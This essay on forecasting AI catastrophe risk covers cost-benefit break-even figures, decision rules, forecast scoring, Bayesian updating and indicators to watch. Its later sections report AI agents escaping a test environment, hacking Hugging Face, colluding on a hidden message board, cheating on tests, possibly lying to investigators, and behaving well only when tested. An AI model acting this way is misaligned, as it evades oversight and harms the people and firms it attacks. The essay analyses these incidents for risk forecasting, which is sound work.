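Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects to the assumption that a dollar can become infinitely valuable. He argues that its value should become very large, but not infinite, when people are close to death. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for global warming, both of which give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. If γ is 2, the expected benefit of an extra unit of consumption is 13 with the thin-tailed distribution and infinite with the fat-tailed one.

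If the benefit stops rising at 10°C, when consumption in Pindyck's formula has fallen by 91%, the two figures are almost the same, at 12.6 and 12.8. If it stops rising at 5°C, the thin tail gives the higher figure. But Weitzman's worry still applies in this example, because if the benefit keeps rising until consumption has fallen by 99%, the fat-tailed figure reaches 63 while the thin-tailed one stays at 13.

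William Nordhaus makes a similar point about asteroids. Under the standard formula, humanity should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a hit, even one in 100 billion billion, but no society behaves like this. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he adds that the theorem includes no policies. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, they have no bearing on what to do.

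Nordhaus also describes a practical test. An analyst works out the best policy while ignoring events rarer than one in 100 years, then repeats this with a cutoff of one in 1,000 years, one in 10,000 and so on. If the best policy stops changing, the analyst can safely ignore the rest of the tail; otherwise, the tail determines the decision. Nordhaus found that the tail in historical data on consumption collapses was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. This finding is less reassuring for AI, which those data don't cover.

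#### What carries over to extinction

Extinction can produce an infinite loss even without a fat tail. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) points out that if γ is at least 1, any chance of zero consumption makes expected welfare infinitely negative under the standard formula. A forecaster who enters extinction into the formula as zero GDP will then get an infinite loss, even if the probability of extinction is one in a trillion.

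Treating extinction as extreme poverty is a mistake because a person with no consumption is dead and doesn't value an extra dollar. Millner calls it absurd to let consumption fall to zero without allowing for a change in population. Jones avoids this by giving death a value of zero and life a positive but limited value. The loss to people alive today then can't exceed the value of all their lives, so the dismal theorem does not apply.

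It matters more for outcomes that people survive. If AI systems took control and left billions of people barely able to feed themselves, the loss would depend heavily on how bad life near starvation is. It also matters to anyone who counts future generations, because nobody knows how many people there would be without a catastrophe. The expected loss then depends mostly on the number the analyst assumes, just as it depended on Weitzman's minimum. Shulman and Thornley avoid this by counting mainly people who are already alive, but this leaves out what some people consider the greatest loss.

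### Deciding without an agreed probability

People who disagree about the risk can often still agree on a decision. One way to find out is to calculate how much a policy would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost:

break-even reduction = cost of the policy / value of the lives at stake

At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. The table applies the formula to four policies. The cost of delay comes from Sytsma's estimate, in the RAND study, that getting AI agents a month sooner is worth $1.4 trillion.

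| Policy | Cost | Break-even reduction if everyone would die | If a tenth would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's AI budget for ten years | $10 billion | 0.0003 points | 0.003 points |
| Spending 1% of GDP on safety for one year | $325 billion | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |
| Delaying advanced AI by a month | $1.4 trillion | 0.04 points | 0.4 points |
| Delaying advanced AI by a year | $17 trillion | 0.5 points | 5 points |

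The smallest budget is easy to justify. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 1,000 should still support that budget if it would remove at least a three-hundredth of the risk. A year's delay is much harder to judge. The median LEAP expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if AI progress is rapid. To be justified, the delay would have to remove a tenth of that risk if the catastrophe would kill everyone, or all of it if the catastrophe would kill a tenth of people. How deadly the catastrophe would be and what people would do with the extra year matter more to this decision than whether the probability is 4% or 6%.

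The break-even figures would be lower if they counted foreign lives and higher if they included discounting. Other countries could also share the cost. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a $1 trillion measure lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

Jones's limits for adopting AI work in the same way. If γ is 2 and AI would raise growth to 10% without lengthening lives, the limit is 4.9%. Two people who put the risk at 0.5% and 3% should accept the AI, and two who put it at 10% and 25% should refuse it. People need to settle a disagreement about the risk only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit. If all four expect AI to double lifespans, the limit rises to 29% and they should all accept it.

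#### Policies that work in several futures

Another approach is to look for a policy that does reasonably well whichever view is right. In the invented example below, each person gains 20 years of consumption if AI goes well and loses 180 years if it causes extinction. The delay from testing lowers the gain to 18 years. If AI is dangerous, adopting it at full speed brings a 20% chance of extinction. Testing cuts that to 1% if the danger is fixable, but only to 15% if it is stubborn. The table shows the average gain or loss per person, in years of consumption.

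| Policy | AI is harmless | Danger is fixable | Danger is stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Testing first | 18 | 16 | −12 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Millner notes that economists have several decision rules for unknown probabilities. A very cautious rule is to choose the policy whose worst result is least bad, which here is the ban. Another is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best choice in a given future. Under that rule the choice is testing, which is at most 12 years worse than the best choice, compared with 20 years for the ban and 36 for full speed.

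Rough probabilities can also be enough to make the decision. Testing has the best average result for anyone who thinks the fixable danger has more than about a 5% chance and the stubborn danger less than about 57%. Many people who disagree strongly about the exact risk would fall within those ranges. The result depends on the example's invented numbers, especially how much testing helps, so an analyst should check whether the ranking holds with less favourable ones.

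Measures that also prevent smaller disasters are the easiest to defend, because the case for them can rest on past events instead of a forecast of extinction. Shulman and Thornley argue that their pandemic measures are worthwhile even if they only make another Covid-19 less likely. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

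A similar argument for AI can start from the median LEAP expert's forecast, which implies about a 3.9% yearly chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If each event did $100 billion in damage, the expected cost would be $3.9 billion a year. A safety budget of $1 billion a year would then pay for itself if it prevented about a quarter of these events, even if the chance of extinction were zero. The case would be weaker if most events met the threshold through deaths alone, because 50 deaths count as only $500 million.

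## Testing and revising the forecast

Forecasters usually find out how good they are by waiting to see what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has them tie each prediction to something measurable and set a deadline for checking it. Harford points out that this method is unsatisfactory for predictions of human extinction, since no one would be left to check them. It also works badly for rare catastrophes in general.

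### Why ordinary scoring fails

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance over the next ten years and another gives it 10%. If the ten years pass safely, the first had given that result a 99% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence favours the first forecaster by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.90). Someone who had trusted both equally should now give the first a 52% chance of being right. At that rate, it would take about 240 safe years to favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1.

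An extinction would immediately favour the second forecaster by 10 to 1, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts, which distorts the incentives. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives, someone who honestly gave extinction a 10% chance scores 0.01, while someone who entered 0% scores a perfect 0. Because forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, entering 0% always gets the best score, whatever the forecaster believes.

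In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conclude that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Substitutes for waiting

#### Nearer events

People who expect a catastrophe usually expect other events to happen first, and forecasters can score predictions of those events. For example, the 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years. Suppose that the risks are independent and that none of them leads to a catastrophe in that time. A forecaster who gave each risk a 10% chance would have given this outcome a probability of 15%, and one who gave each a 1% chance would have given it 83%. The evidence would favour the lower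 forecast by about 5.6 to 1.

The true ratio would be smaller because the risks overlap, and the experts could reply that somebody had acted in time. Even so, a forecaster would learn more from five years of this than from waiting a century to see whether extinction happens.

Nearer events that bear directly on extinction are harder to find. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together a group who put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a group who put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

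#### Consistency

A forecaster can also check whether a set of probabilities fits together. The Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts by four AI models on its risk dashboard, AIRO, in September 2026:

| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

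The probabilities are consistent with each other, because they never fall as the deadline gets later and the risk from AI never exceeds the total risk. But they imply that the yearly risk from AI jumps from 0.01% in the first year to about 0.14% a year over the next three. Anyone who adopts the figures should be able to explain that jump.

Conditional forecasts need a similar check. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The overall probability averages over fast and slow progress, so if fast progress raises the risk, slow progress must lower it. If the 75th percentile represents the faster half of futures, the risk in the slower half must average about 0.27%. This check matters because, as Alexander reports, AI models did significantly worse on conditional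 questions than on ordinary ones when researchers tested them about a year ago.

Consistency exposes mistakes, but it can't show that a forecast is right. A person who answers 0% to every question is perfectly consistent.

#### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward effort on questions that nobody can settle. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person for a forecast close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and look for the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

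They tested the idea on 1,284 people, who each made ten forecasts, less than four weeks ahead, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and share prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for coming close to superforecasters' answers, and a third at random. The first two groups' central forecasts were about equally accurate, and both groups beat the third. When the researchers scored each person's forecast across the whole range of outcomes, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

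The method's inventors acknowledge several weaknesses. People may adjust their answers to match a bias they expect in others, or ignore something important because they doubt the others know it. They may also settle for a lazy answer. If three people have to estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree, they can all write zero. Friends in different groups could also collude. Large teams, anonymity and a requirement to explain one's reasoning reduce these problems.

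For human extinction from AI, the choice of panel matters more than any of this. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance by 2100 at about 0.4%, while AI experts put it at about 3%. Someone paid to match either panel should give that panel's estimate, and the scoring would reward both answers without showing which panel was right.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

The most direct evidence comes from the same tournament. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all with short deadlines. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risks, including extinction, were close to zero, and none were statistically significant.

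Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI. Both groups had forecast results on four AI benchmarks, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Climate specialists also expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did, but they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they study, which would weaken the AI results as evidence in favour of the experts, who were the more worried group.

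Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favored the no-change rule. That rule would also forecast human survival, but its good record on these questions isn't evidence that humanity will survive.

Later studies have found similar results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who predicted AI developments a year ahead. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on benchmark questions than those who expected this later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Three-quarters of all participants gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, so the survey had few sceptics for comparison.

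The group's median forecasts were more accurate for benchmarks than for effects on the world. The group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. A catastrophe is an effect on the world, so the group's record on benchmarks is less relevant to catastrophe forecasts than its record on such effects.

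Todd (October 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give rapid progress more weight than superforecasters do, which raises the overall risk estimate if rapid progress is more dangerous. The review doesn't show that superforecasters are wrong about what very capable AI would do to people.

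Debate hasn't settled that question either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion during the tournament, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either side's views. *Is it so much to ask* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people who forecast the near future well can also forecast the distant future. The next batch of tournament questions can be checked in 2030, as can the economists' first growth forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Until then, neither side's record gives a forecaster much reason to prefer its long-run estimate.

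### How far one event should move the forecast

A forecaster who can't test the final probability can still revise it systematically. Suppose the world is either high-risk, with a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, or ordinary, with a 1% chance. A forecaster gives the high-risk world a probability of 10%, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 2.9%. Then something happens that is three times as likely in the high-risk world as in the ordinary one. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

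new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the event is in the high-risk world

Multiplying the old odds of 10 to 90 by three gives 30 to 90, or a probability of 25%. This roughly doubles the overall chance of catastrophe, to 5.75%.

The "three times" is a judgement, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Event's likelihood in the high-risk world, compared with the ordinary one | New probability of the high-risk world |
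|---|---|
| A third as likely | 3.6% |
| Equally likely | 10% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 14% |
| 3 times as likely | 25% |
| 10 times as likely | 53% |

If an event would raise the forecast, its absence has to lower it. Suppose the event had a 60% chance of happening by a certain date in the high-risk world and 20% in the ordinary one. If the date passes without it, the probability of the high-risk world should fall from 10% to 5.3%. If the chances were 6% and 2%, the probability would fall only to 9.6%. If forecasters raise their estimates after every alarming event but never lower them after a quiet year, the estimates will drift upwards regardless of the actual risk.

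Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. Two independent events, each three times as likely in the high-risk world, raise the probability of that world from 10% to 50%. A hacking incident, the investigation of it and a lawsuit over it are mostly one event, so treating them as independent would raise the probability too much.

Forecasters who use Bayes' rule must also choose a starting probability. Someone who starts at 0.1% would reach only 0.3% after the event that moves another person from 10% to 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that there is no suitable group of similar past cases to start from. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Careful updating doesn't answer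 this objection, so the changes in a forecast are easier to defend than its level.

### What to watch

The four indicators below are observable within a few years. Each can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the danger.

| Indicator | Possible measure | What a rise would suggest | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm events | AI events with over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Safeguards are failing in use | More use of AI, better reporting |
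| Speed of AI research | How fast models improve on a fixed set of tasks | Rapid progress is likelier, with less time to adapt | Training aimed at those tasks |
| Cheating in tests | Share of test runs in which agents break the rules | Developers are training systems that chase scores | Harder tests, better detection |
| Government restrictions | Releases blocked on safety grounds | Officials see a danger and can act on it | Trade policy, international rivalry |

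#### Harm events

The threshold for harm events should be low enough that some events will meet it. The Forecasting Research Institute's question requires 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), uses a lower threshold for damage. He defines AI-enabled terrorism by 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is close to the definitions in some AI laws.

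Smaller failures are more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But American companies report such incidents voluntarily, as a congressman complains in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If Congress made reporting compulsory, the count would jump even if the systems had become safer.

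#### The speed of AI research

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other forecasters can't fully check the estimate. Forecasters should use this evidence to change the probability of rapid progress, but not to raise the risk of catastrophe given rapid progress, because it doesn't show how dangerous rapid progress would be.

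#### Cheating

The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that shows how often AI agents cheat on its tests. The rates range from under 1% of runs for one leading model to over 60% for another, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But a system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would also have a low rate, so the tracker is better at revealing bad behaviour than at ruling it out.

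#### Restrictions

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because the models were already out. A forecaster who wants to know whether governments can act should probably write the indicator to include such cases.

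Restrictions are also easy to misread because governments are more likely to impose them when the danger is high. Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe the same problem with masks. A forecaster might expect more Covid-19 deaths under a mask mandate, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying, and still believe that masks save lives. Forecasters could therefore raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe after a restriction, even if the restriction made catastrophe less likely.

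### Two readings of a warning

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 of them took part in a wider effort to cheat on the tests, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

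One reading is that such an incident raises the risk. The agents had cooperated, and some gave up their own success for the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" and doubted there would be another warning in time. The investigators relied on one of the models involved to search the records, and weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the inquiry's terms and limited it to one week of the two-month episode.

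On the other reading, visible failures lead people to correct them. OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring. Harvard Gazette reports that OpenAI later announced a pause in training its most advanced models. Members of Congress proposed independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Some LEAP panellists had predicted this kind of response.

Both readings can be right, because the incident is evidence about the systems and also changes what people do. In the example above, the event raised the chance of catastrophe from 2.9% to 5.75%. The response would have to cut the risk in both worlds by about half to bring it back to 2.9%. A forecaster who thinks a new security plan does that much can keep the forecast at 2.9%, while one who thinks it removes a tenth of the risk should raise the forecast to about 5.2%.

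On the hopeful reading, companies learn from failures, so similar incidents should become rarer relative to how much people use AI agents, perhaps within a year or two. If the rate doesn't fall, the forecaster should trust the next announcement of reforms less. A fall would be weaker evidence of learning if developers had only trained their systems out of the behaviour that testers could see.

### Rules for revision

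A forecaster should choose review dates in advance, such as every January and July, and publish the result even if nothing changes. Otherwise, reviews will tend to follow frightening headlines, and the quiet periods that should lower the forecast will go unrecorded. A larger review should follow in 2030, when the tournament and the economists' survey provide new results.

Between those dates, only triggers fixed in advance should change the figure. For each trigger, the forecaster writes down what counts, who decides, the probability that it happens by a given date, and how much more likely it is in the high-risk world. The last number is the most important to fix early, because after a shocking event almost anyone can argue for a factor of ten or a factor of one. Some triggers should lower the figure, such as two years without a serious escape from a test environment. Market prices make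 poor triggers because real interest rates move for many other reasons. If something unforeseen happens, the forecaster can still change the figure but should label the change as an exception.

The probabilities assigned to the triggers also give the forecaster a track record. A forecaster who gave ten such events a 30% chance each and saw eight of them happen would have evidence, long before 2050, that their probabilities were too low.

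Old figures should stay in view, with a reason for each change. The record below is invented and continues the earlier example:

| Date | Chance of AI catastrophe by the end of 2050 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 2.9% | First forecast |
| April 2027 | 5.7% | Trigger: agents escape from a test and damage a power grid |
| January 2028 | 5.5% | No new events, but fewer years remain |
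| July 2028 | 3.2% | Method: a new panel halves the risk in the high-risk world |

Without the last column, a reader would think the world had become much safer in the first half of 2028, even though only the experts had changed. The fall in January 2028 could also mislead readers, because the chance of a catastrophe before a fixed deadline shrinks as the deadline approaches. The forecaster should therefore also publish the chance of a catastrophe within the next ten years.

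When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's importance in 2040, it compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had responded both times, so that a change in respondents would not be mistaken for a change in opinion. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the ten-point scale, 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The small rise in the average therefore combined increases and decreases.

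A record of this kind matters even more for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which runs every week and uses whichever eligible models score highest on a capability index. At its launch, the four models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. If the model with the lowest forecast had been replaced by one that matched the highest, the median would have risen to at least 6.75% without any new evidence about the risk. Less than two weeks after those forecasts, Harford gave the dashboard's figure as under 5%. A dated log of every run, listing the models used, would show whether the forecast had changed or one of the published figures was wrong.
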